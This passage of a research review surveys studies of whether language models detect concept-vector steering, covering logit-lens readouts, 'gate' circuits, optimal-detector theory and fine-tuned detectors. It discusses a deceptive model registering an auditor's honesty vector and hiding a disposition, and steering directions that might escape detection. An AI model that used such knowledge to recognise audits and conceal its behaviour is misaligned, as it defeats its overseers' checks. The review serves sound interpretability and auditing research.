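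The post's preferred explanation is that steering makes the model less certain, which moves Δ towards zero from either side. The post tests this with reversed questions, such as whether the Earth is round and whether this was a trial without an injection. As predicted, steering made several models less sure that the Earth is round. But it also made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more likely to say that nobody had injected anything, which the explanation doesn't predict. Across all the questions, Δ still tended to move towards zero.

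Uncertainty alone can bring Δ up to zero but not past it, so "yes" would never become the more likely answer. In Lindsey's published examples, including the one with capital letters, the model always wrote its most likely next token and still reported a thought. Uncertainty doesn't easily explain those answers, though Lindsey deliberately picked vectors and strengths that worked. Uncertainty more easily explains the 20% success rate, because in those trials Lindsey sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

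In another test from the post, models were asked about one concept while being steered with either that concept or a different one. A model that could identify the injected concept should answer "yes" more often when the two matched, but none of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. A member of another research group objected in a comment that steering continued while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the injected concept easier to name. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by steering only an earlier part of the conversation, and still found evidence that a Qwen model could identify the concept.

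### Finding the steered sentence

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that steering Llama 3.1 8B changed Δ by almost the same amount for different questions. They steered one sentence of the prompt and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Counting a rise in Δ as detection gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3% at the earliest layer and highest strength. But Δ rose by 3.19 on average for this question and by 3.22 for factual questions with the answer no. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999.

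Despite that apparent success, the model still favoured "no", because steering raised Δ by 3.19 from −3.96, to about −0.8. The close match may also be particular to this model and these questions, since *Introspection or entropy?* found that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters moved much further towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts than on factual ones. Hahami and colleagues don't claim that their result explains Claude's answers, and they leave open whether larger models have an ability this one lacks.

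The researchers then designed a test in which a general push towards answering "yes" would not help. The model saw ten sentences, was told that one of them contained an injected thought, and had to give its number. They steered each of the ten in turn, so a preference for a particular position or sentence could not produce high accuracy. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In another test, it had to say which of two sentences had been steered more strongly, and was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

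Both abilities were limited to early layers. The best result with ten sentences came from steering layer 2, and from layer 11 onwards accuracy was no better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues tracked the model's attention to explain this. After they steered one of five sentences at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to that sentence. In their explanation, later layers then had to turn this information into an answer while the effect of the steering gradually faded from the residual stream, and steering a late layer left too little computation to do this.

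This is strong evidence that the steering leaves a trace that later computation can use, but it doesn't show that the model understands the trace as an injected thought. Steering may simply make a sentence stand out, and the model might then also choose that sentence when asked which is most important. Asking an unrelated question like this about the same ten sentences would test that explanation, much as the factual questions did for "yes" answers.

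### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest models with public weights, can correctly report that something is unusual without being able to identify it. They repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts and measured detection and identification separately. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure, averaged over steering strengths.

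| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Identification rate | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates exclude garbled and irrelevant answers, which were common at high steering strengths, so they aren't the share of all steered trials in which the model detected steering. In both models, detection was highest when the researchers steered a layer in the first third of the model, much earlier than the best layer in Claude.

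When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but the guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. In Lindsey's unsteered trials, "apple" was also one of the two most common guesses when a less restricted version of Claude Opus 4 wrongly reported a thought. Models seem to default to "apple" when they have to name something.

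Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the name of the injected concept. This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Without steering, the models still never reported an injected thought.
- When they stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer, its detection rate hardly changed. But it mentioned the right concept much less often if they had steered a middle or late layer.
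- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer on average, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

This suggests that the models first detect something unusual, and that continued steering later helps them name the concept. Lindsey's results are compatible with this. Lindsey was not surprised that a model names the concept once it has reported an injection, and suggested that the report itself might come from a mechanism that detects unusual activations.

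Lederman and Mahowald also tested for a kind of "yes" bias that Lindsey's 20 questions could not reveal. They kept the wording of the experiment but replaced the injected thought with something the model should deny. At one of the settings where detection worked best, steering made Qwen claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are lower than the roughly 30% to 60% for injected thoughts, but they suggest that part of the effect comes from the model accepting whatever the experimenter describes.

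At many layers, Qwen was also about as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers, it reported one in the other model much less often. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this interpretation after finding that their prompt about the other model was much longer. An equally long prompt about Qwen itself reduced its detection rate in the same way. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

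### Newer Claude models

No published study appears to have repeated Lindsey's test on a Claude model released in 2026. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identified a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can describe more readily than the rest of its processing. This might help explain why Claude reports some injected concepts more easily than others, but Claude could report a concept without being able to tell that somebody else put it there.

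*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reran existing versions of the test on many open models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, and that companies with access to the most promising models should now show that those models are different. Anthropic could do this by repeating the test on its newest models, using Lederman and Mahowald's absurd questions as controls, and publishing the logits as well as the answers.

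## What open models register about steering but do not report

A model may register steering even when its output denies it. Only Anthropic can check this for Claude, but anyone can inspect the activations of a model with public weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inspected those of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its output denied nearly every injection, although its later layers strongly favoured "yes" until the last few reversed the answer.

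### Reading an answer before the last layer

They used the *logit lens*, which shows what a model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer. A transformer ends by multiplying its last activation by a matrix W, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

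Ignoring the rescaling, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the logits for "yes" and "no". If it is (4, 1) at layer 60, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 95%. If the remaining layers add (−1, 5), the final activation is (3, 6) and the probability falls to 5%. The method is approximate because W fits the last layer's format, and earlier layers may store information differently.

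### A "no" that hides a "yes"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers, but only while it processed a description of the experiment and a scripted reply. They then stopped steering and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. They started its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in that probability had to come from activations that the model had stored earlier in the conversation.

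Steering raised the average probability of "yes" across nine concepts from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change too small to notice by counting answers. The logit lens showed a gap between steered and unsteered trials starting at about layer 48. In steered trials, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% at layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without it, and false positives rose by only 0.6 points. These are average probabilities of one token, not shares of written answers. Without steering, the document raised Δ, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", by about 1.4. It also increased the effect of steering on Δ from about 0.4 to about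 4.4.

It's less clear why the document helped. Averaged over steered and unsteered trials, it raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, while accuracy with the other documents, including one about gardening, was at most 57%. But accuracy with the same document rose to 84% when the researchers described the experiment falsely, telling the model that they had fine-tuned its weights. When they instead asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler.

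In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because the model then also said "yes" when it wasn't being steered. An auditor therefore learns very little from a "no" after asking a model only once, in one wording, whether it noticed anything.

The controls mostly suggest that the effect is specific. Answers to factual questions moved by less than 0.2 points, but, as in Lindsey's experiment, a push on Δ might not show up in them. Questions that invite mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control. Their answers moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they moved more than the answer to the question about injected thoughts. With the document, however, the answer about injected thoughts moved by 39.1 points, more than any control. Random vectors of the same length added only 0.24 points on average across 16 prompts, compared with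 21.1 for concept vectors.

### Whether the signal says which concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and read its choice at layer 62. They measured the *mutual information* between the injected and chosen concepts, which is how much the choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. The document raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for nine equally likely concepts.

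They shuffled the list and stopped steering before the question, so a tendency to write the concept's name couldn't produce the right number. But accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the readout identified programming 99.7% of the time and bread 0.2% of the time, and it chose programming in 43% of trials overall. The highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance.

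Lederman and Mahowald object that this kind of readout doesn't distinguish a lingering effect of steering from detection of the injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The vector could leave a representation of programming in the stored activations, which the model uses to answer a question about programming without detecting that it was injected.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same fading "yes" in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at steered trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without steering. It fell again in the late layers. Steering lowered this ratio for ordinary questions whose correct answer was no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the signal.

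### A circuit that suppresses the default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a circuit that could explain why models deny injections they have registered. But the circuit is in Gemma 3 27B, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether the same features cause the fading in Qwen.

The researchers steered layer 37 of Gemma's 62 layers with vectors for 500 concepts. The average detection rate was 38%, with no false positives, but rates varied widely by concept. Gemma reported 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none. It always reported garlic but never silk or irony. When steered with irony, it denied having an injected thought and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the vector affected the answer without being reported. Gemma generally did better with concrete concepts, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns,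 so results for one model may not predict how easily another would detect an honesty vector.

The absence of false positives also depends on the trial number in the prompt. The researchers used only the numbers 1 to 10. Some other numbers caused false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report apples.

To find the circuit, they used *transcoders*, separate networks that imitate an MLP with a large dictionary of features. They picked the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "no" and called them *gates*. The top gate is also active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no". It is most active without steering and weakens as steering strengthens in either direction.

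Features in earlier layers, which the researchers call *evidence carriers*, cause this weakening. Each becomes more active as steering moves the activation further in some direction, and together they suppress the gates. A simplified version with two carriers and one gate shows why the circuit needs two stages. Let x be the distance that steering has moved the activation along one direction:

c₁ = ReLU(x)

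c₂ = ReLU(−x)

g = ReLU(3 − c₁ − c₂)

Without steering, the gate g is 3. With x = 2 the first carrier lowers it to 1, and with x = −2 the second carrier does the same. If the model answers "no" whenever g is above 2, it reports an injection in both cases. But because g is 1 both times, the model can't use it to name what was injected.

Setting the 200 gates back to their unsteered values reduced Gemma's detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their steered values into unsteered runs made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore account for much of the reporting, but not all. The carriers' effect is spread across far more components, and reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting about 441,000 of them.

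Naming the concept depends less on the gates. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer so that Gemma had to name a concept, it named the correct one 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%.

Some carriers are related to the concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to granite, and others respond to interjections in informal text. Both kinds are active on natural inputs, unlike the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. Gemma seems to detect steering with features that it also uses for ordinary text, so keeping steered activations close to natural ones may not be enough to prevent detection.

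### Opposite vectors that both trigger a report

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". If w is this direction and v is the steering vector, the model would report an injection whenever w · v exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be positive, because the model reports no injection when v is zero. For two concept vectors A and B, w · (B − A) is the negative of w · (A − B), so at most one of the two differences could trigger a report.

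The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of concepts with detection rates of at least 32% and 1,000 pairs with lower rates. Steering with the difference between the two concepts triggered detection, whichever was subtracted from the other, in 23.3% of the first group and 3.2% of the second. A single "yes" direction can't explain this.

A second test, however, shows that one direction does affect detection. The researchers took the difference between the mean vectors of the two groups of concepts and swapped the components along it. When the more detectable concepts received components from the less detectable ones, their detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except this component lowered the rate almost as much, to 44.4%.

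These tests don't rule out every simple alternative. If steering only makes the model uncertain, as *Introspection or entropy?* proposes, two opposite vectors could both produce reports. But the vectors for 55 concepts did so in 90% of trials, which uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain.

### Where the ability comes from

The base version of Gemma reported injections in about 40% of steered trials and 42.3% of unsteered ones, so its reports did not distinguish between the two. The researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B to find out which stage of later training changes this, because its developers published a version after each stage. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate example answers. The next stage, *direct preference optimization*, uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

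The researchers themselves also trained the supervised version on 5,000 preference pairs, in several ways. A negative number in the table means the model reported injections more often without steering than with it.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Official, after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Official, after preference training | +9.8 |
| Researchers' preference training | +14.4 |
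| Researchers' fine-tuning on preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| Preference training with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Preference training with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The ability seems to depend on comparing good and bad answers during training, whatever their subject. Training only on multilingual pairs gave +14.9 points, and training only on code gave +8.3. The researchers didn't identify why this works. Preference training may mainly teach the model to answer "no" reliably by default. Without that default, a "yes" carries no information. If so, a base model could register steering without its answers showing it. But the researchers found that the top gate responded to steering much more weakly in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that training builds part of the circuit.

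### Making the model readier to report

Later training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests and, often, to deny having thoughts. The researchers computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed it from Gemma's activations. At a steering strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, but OLMo's largest gain was only 14.6 points. Removing a random direction mostly didn't help.

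Removing the refusal direction may have made Gemma more likely to report steering without making it any better at registering it. If we take the averages at face value, steering added about 3.1 to Δ after the removal. It had already added at least that much before, if the original false-positive rate was below 0.5%. The Qwen document, by contrast, greatly increased the effect of steering on Δ.

The researchers also trained a *bias vector*, which they added permanently to the MLP output at layer 29. They trained it on 400 concepts to make Gemma report injections when they happened and deny them otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 75 points without causing false positives. Because the vector is the same whether or not anyone steers the model, it can't by itself signal steering. That information must come from the rest of the network, which supports the researchers'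 view that Gemma could already detect injections before this training.

However, the bias vector made Gemma worse at detecting a different intervention: its success at recognizing answers that someone else had written for it fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Gemma also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer, doing so in 21.5% of cases on one test, down from 37.5%. Better reports of steering therefore don't imply better self-knowledge in general.

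### When the prompt does not mention injections

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also repeats Lindsey's test without the explanation. The prompt asks only whether the model notices anything unusual, which is closer to a real audit. The detection rate fell and false positives rose in both Gemma and Qwen3 235B. According to the paper's summary on LessWrong, the same happened with a prompt that only hinted at injections.

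This is probably the most important result for auditors, because the high detection rates come from prompts that tell the model what to look for. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues succeeded with a vague question, but their prompt still told the model that they would make a concept more salient in half of the trials.

Even asking the model whether it notices anything unusual makes the task easier than it would be in an audit. The researchers measured the gates just before Gemma answered a question about injected thoughts, where the default answer is "no". If an auditor asks about foreign policy instead, there may be no default "no" to suppress, and the carriers may respond to the vector without affecting the answer much. But fewer reports don't prove that the model registers less, because none of these prompts tests what happens to the carriers when nobody asks.

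### Attention heads that report where the steering was

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a different two-part circuit in three smaller models. They marked ten tokens in a prompt and steered either one of them or none. The model had to answer with the steered token's label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. The task resembles Hahami and colleagues' test with ten sentences, but the "none" option means it can also measure false positives. The table averages results over six ways of labelling the tokens.

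| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position when steered | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Correct "none" when not steered | 89% | 63% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The first row includes only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so it overstates how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

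Using activation patching, Zou and colleagues found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers of each model that influence whether it reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select the position. To separate the two roles, they gave the gate heads outputs from a run with steering at one position and the router heads outputs from a run with steering at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had unsteered outputs, the models often answered "none" even if the router heads had steered outputs.

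Concepts that the models located well caused only slightly larger changes in the gate heads' inputs than concepts they located poorly, but these changes lined up better with what the heads respond to. In Qwen, for example, the largest change was 1.22 times as big, while the heads responded to it 1.80 times as strongly per unit of size. Choosing a different steering direction may therefore be a more effective way to avoid detection than weakening the steering.

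Both studies conclude that models detect a change separately from working out its content or location, but they differ on which parts of the model matter. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, no single attention head was important and MLPs accounted for most of the effect. Zou and colleagues found that a few heads had large effects. They object that the other study used transcoders, which only approximate the model's computation, and relied on a language model to grade free-form answers. Their own method also has a weakness, because they chose the gate heads by searching for sets that change the reports, though these sets had larger effects than random sets of the same size.

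Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A model that has to locate steering at an earlier token must carry that information to the end of the prompt, and only attention can do this. Zou and colleagues didn't study how MLPs process the signal at each token, and they left free-form and unprompted reports to future work. Until someone runs both tasks on one model, we won't know whether the two circuits are parts of the same mechanism or separate.

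### From registering steering to acting on it

A signal in the logit lens shows that information about the steering reached a layer, but not that the model uses this information. The patching experiments show that models do use it to answer a question about injections, because changing the gates or gate heads changes the report. A deceptive model would have to use the information for something else, such as deciding whether to reveal a hidden loyalty, and the components that control a "no" to the experimenter's question may not influence that decision.

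The vectors in these experiments also differ from those in audits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a vector closer to a safety concern, the difference between their Qwen model and a version fine-tuned into broad misalignment. The vector raised the probability of "yes" by only 2.0 points on average for questions about injection, compared with 16.6 points for unrelated questions without a clear answer. They don't count this as detection.

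Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads to tell whether a model has registered an intervention. This would be more reliable than asking the model, which may deny it, but a response in these heads would not show that the model had changed its behaviour because of the steering.

An auditor could test that by steering a model towards honesty while holding the evidence carriers or gate heads at their unsteered values. If a hidden disposition then appeared, the model's earlier good behaviour probably depended on registering the steering. None of these studies ran this test on a model with a hidden disposition. The result would also be hard to interpret, because resetting the carriers could weaken the honesty vector itself, and the model might register the resetting too.

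## Models fine-tuned to report steering

Untrained models report steering unreliably, but a few hours of training can make them more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to say whether someone had steered them and with which concept. The best model reported 95.5% of injections when the concepts were absent from its training, and none of the seven reported an injection in the main test's unsteered trials. But the training didn't make the models harder to steer, and it damaged other abilities, including one model's refusal of harmful requests.

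### The best possible detector

Before training anything, Fonseca Rivera and Africa worked out how well an ideal detector could do. A transformer always computes the same activation for the same prompt, so they looked at how the activation varies across similar prompts. They assumed it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) for the prompt x and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each component of the activation varies and how the components vary together. Steering with vector v at strength α adds αv to the mean and leaves Σ unchanged.

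Suppose the detector knows all of these quantities. It can then compare how probable the activation h' is with and without steering. The terms that are quadratic in h' cancel, because Σ is the same in both cases, and the logarithm of the ratio is

α · vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ(x)) − ½α² · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false-positive rate can beat one that reports steering whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold. Only the first term depends on h', so the detector needs just one number:

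s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ(x))

It subtracts the expected activation, gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway, and measures how far the rest points along v. Without steering, s has mean 0 and variance vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Steering raises the mean to α · vᵀΣ⁻¹v and doesn't change the variance. The signal-to-noise ratio is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

For example, suppose an activation has two independent numbers. Across similar prompts, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. For the steering vector (1, 0), vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/2² = 0.25, so the SNR is 0.5α. For (0, 1), vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/0.5² = 4, so the SNR is 2α. The table shows detection rates for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, which puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the unsteered mean.

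| Strength α | SNR for (0, 1) | Detection rate | SNR for (1, 0) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 37% | 0.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 95% | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 8 | nearly 100% | 2 | 37% |

Detection rises sharply with steering strength because most of a bell curve's mass is in the middle. At low strengths, only the tail of the steered distribution is above the threshold, and a modest increase in strength moves most of the distribution past it. Steering along the first number needs four times the strength for the same detection rate, because natural variation hides the change.

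A detector built for one vector can also miss another. The ideal detector for (0, 1) doesn't use the first number. At strength 2, it detects (0, 1) 95% of the time. For a vector of the same length whose cosine with (0, 1) is 0.7, the SNR is 2.8 and the detection rate falls to 68%. The rate is 13% at a cosine of 0.3, and 1%, the false-positive rate, for a vector at right angles.

A language model isn't given μ(x), Σ or v, so it has to learn to approximate them during training. After training, Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. It failed to learn to detect injections at strength 0.5 even though the training data included them with the correct answers. The sharp rise in detection fits the theory, but almost any detector with a threshold would produce one, so the prediction about direction is a better test.

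### Teaching models to report injections

The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The 500 training concepts ranged from animals and emotions to Japanese words. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made the vectors the same way as Lindsey, with 152 neutral words for comparison. They added each vector only at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the model, at strengths from 0.5 to 16.

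Half of the conversational training examples had a concept injection and a question such as whether the model detected any injected thoughts. The correct answer named the concept. The other half were controls:

- *Mismatch*: the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one (25% of examples).
- *Noise*: the vector was random but as long as a concept vector, and the correct answer was that there had been no injection (12.5%).
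- *Clean*: there was no injection (12.5%).

The researchers added some multiple-choice questions and an equal number of ordinary instructions, meant to preserve the models' other abilities, bringing the total to 13,656 examples. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, verbs, chess notation and words in 13 languages.

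| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Identification after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't know why some models learned so much better than others. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Gemma did better than a Llama model almost eight times as large. The low figure for the smaller Llama may also depend on the set-up, because that model detected 88% of injections at about the same depth in a separate test of different layers.

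When the researchers told Gemma in the prompt that they were injecting one concept but injected another, it named the injected concept 89% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating the prompt. Accuracy fell to 70% when the prompt contained a long passage about a different concept. In one published example, the researchers injected the concept of a dog after some text about loving cats, and Gemma reported no anomalies.

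The false-positive rate of zero is uncertain because the main test had only 125 clean trials. A model with a true rate of 2.4% would still have about a 5% chance of making no false reports in that many trials. In a test that varied which token received the injection, Gemma's false-positive rate was 4% to 6%, and it was 5% for the last token, the position used in the main test. At a 5% rate, 125 clean trials would produce no false reports only about once in 600 attempts, so something other than chance must explain the difference between the two tests. The false-positive rate is probably low but not zero.

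### A family of directions

A model that had learned to recognize off-distribution activations should detect steering vectors made by any method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used several other methods to make vectors for the same concepts, scaled them to the same average length and tested whether Gemma detected them. The table lists their detection rates and their cosine similarity to the difference-of-means vectors used in training.

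| How the vector was made | Cosine with training method | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Difference of cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.29 | 1% |
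| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 0.29 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection depended almost entirely on the cosine, with a correlation above 0.9. The model had therefore learned to detect a family of directions that included new concepts but not vectors that pointed elsewhere. An ideal detector of arbitrary changes would probably catch random vectors easily, because they mostly point in directions where natural activations vary little.

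However, the noise examples had taught the model to answer "no" to random vectors, so its 0% reporting rate on them doesn't show that it fails to detect them. The model could detect both random and concept vectors but have learned to report only the concept vectors. Training without the noise examples would show whether the model then reports random vectors too.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that steering with PCA or a similar method could avoid detection. That would help only if the vectors still changed behaviour as intended, which this comparison didn't measure. PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most. Here the activations came from 17 prompts per concept, such as requests for a definition or a short story, so the main component may reflect the type of request more than the concept. A vector optimized for its effect on behaviour is a better candidate for avoiding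 detection. The vectors that Tan and colleagues used against sandbagging worked despite being almost at right angles to a difference-of-means vector, but nobody has tested them on a model trained to detect steering.

The tests also left out vectors for behaviours such as honesty or sycophancy. Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that vectors designed to change a behaviour may differ systematically from those in their training set. We therefore can't infer how well these models would detect an auditor's honesty vector from how well they detect "betrayal" or "wisdom".

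### Training small models to locate an injection

No other group appears to have published a replication of these results, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) trained Llama models on the task from *Detecting the Disturbance*, in which the model must say which one of ten sentences was steered. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help with that task. Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the vectors and the suggestions in the prompt, but they didn't ask the models unrelated questions under steering as a control, so a push towards "yes" may account for some of the detections. It can't explain why the models named the right concept so often.

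Training raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over many injection layers and strengths, from 9.6% (about chance) to 60.6%. The gains were smaller for models with 3 billion parameters (14.4% to 34.7%) and 8 billion parameters (16.8% to 28.3%). One reason may be that training used injections only up to layer 15, which covers all of the smallest model but only about half of the largest.

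Training on random vectors taught the models much less. The smallest model reached only 14.9%, and the other two didn't improve. This supports the idea that models learn to recognize the kind of vector they train on. Hahami and colleagues also report that the ability transferred to judging which of two sentences had been steered more strongly. The smallest model's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The rise in accuracy at the best setting, from 49.9% to 100%, is better evidence of transfer.

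This training did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 46.7% for the smallest model and from 69.6% to 67.7% for the largest. The task is narrower, though, because the model has to produce only a number. Hahami and colleagues also did not test whether training changed how well steering worked.

### From different vectors to one shared signal

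Fonseca Rivera and Africa studied how a trained model turns an injection into a report. They ran Gemma on the same prompt with and without steering and took the difference between the activations at each layer, which shows the injection's effect at that layer. They then averaged the final-layer differences over many training concepts and called the direction of this average the *detection direction*.

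For 18 new concepts, the cosine between the change and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. An example with three numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors for anger and fear are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the cosine between them is 0. If later layers turn them into (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), the cosine becomes 0.9. The third number now indicates that some concept was injected, and the first two still indicate which one.

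No single small component of the model seemed to detect steering on its own. Switching off the five most important attention heads in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Freezing all attention outputs in layers 29 and 30 at their unsteered values weakened the signal for some concepts, but removing most of the signal required freezing them in layers 29 to 41.

The researchers then tried to predict the final change Δ directly from the steering vector with a formula of the form

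Δ = Av + b

where the matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b is the same for every concept. They fitted A and b to 140 concepts. On 28 new concepts, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a formula that only rescaled v and 0.31 for one that used only b. It's hard to reconcile the last figure with the cosines of about 0.75. The best constant prediction is the average change, which points in the detection direction, so it should also score about 0.75. If it does, most of the predictable change is the same for all concepts, and the matrix adds fairly little.

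They also added the predicted change directly at the last layer, skipping the layers in between. The model's probability of reporting an injection was then 0.503, compared with 0.502 after ordinary steering. Adding the original steering vector at that layer gave 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309. The report therefore depends on the transformed vector, not the original one. This is only modest evidence about the mechanism, because the last layer is so close to the output that any good copy of the final state would produce nearly the same answer. This probability is also different from the detection rate, since it was about 0.35 without steering, even though the model almost never reports an injection in that case.

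The untrained Gemma transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the result pointed in a different direction, and adding it to the trained model didn't trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation. This is plausible and fits the finding in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that training only a single bias vector made another Gemma model report far more injections. But later layers carry forward any change to the residual stream in some form, whether or not the model detects it as unusual. Such training may therefore install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability, which is why *Can LLMs Introspect?* treats it as evidence of what a model can learn.

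### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models that can detect steering also resist it. They steered five models towards a plausible wrong answer to each of 150 questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer, averaged over steering strengths from 4 to 32.

| Model | Before detection training | After |
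|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

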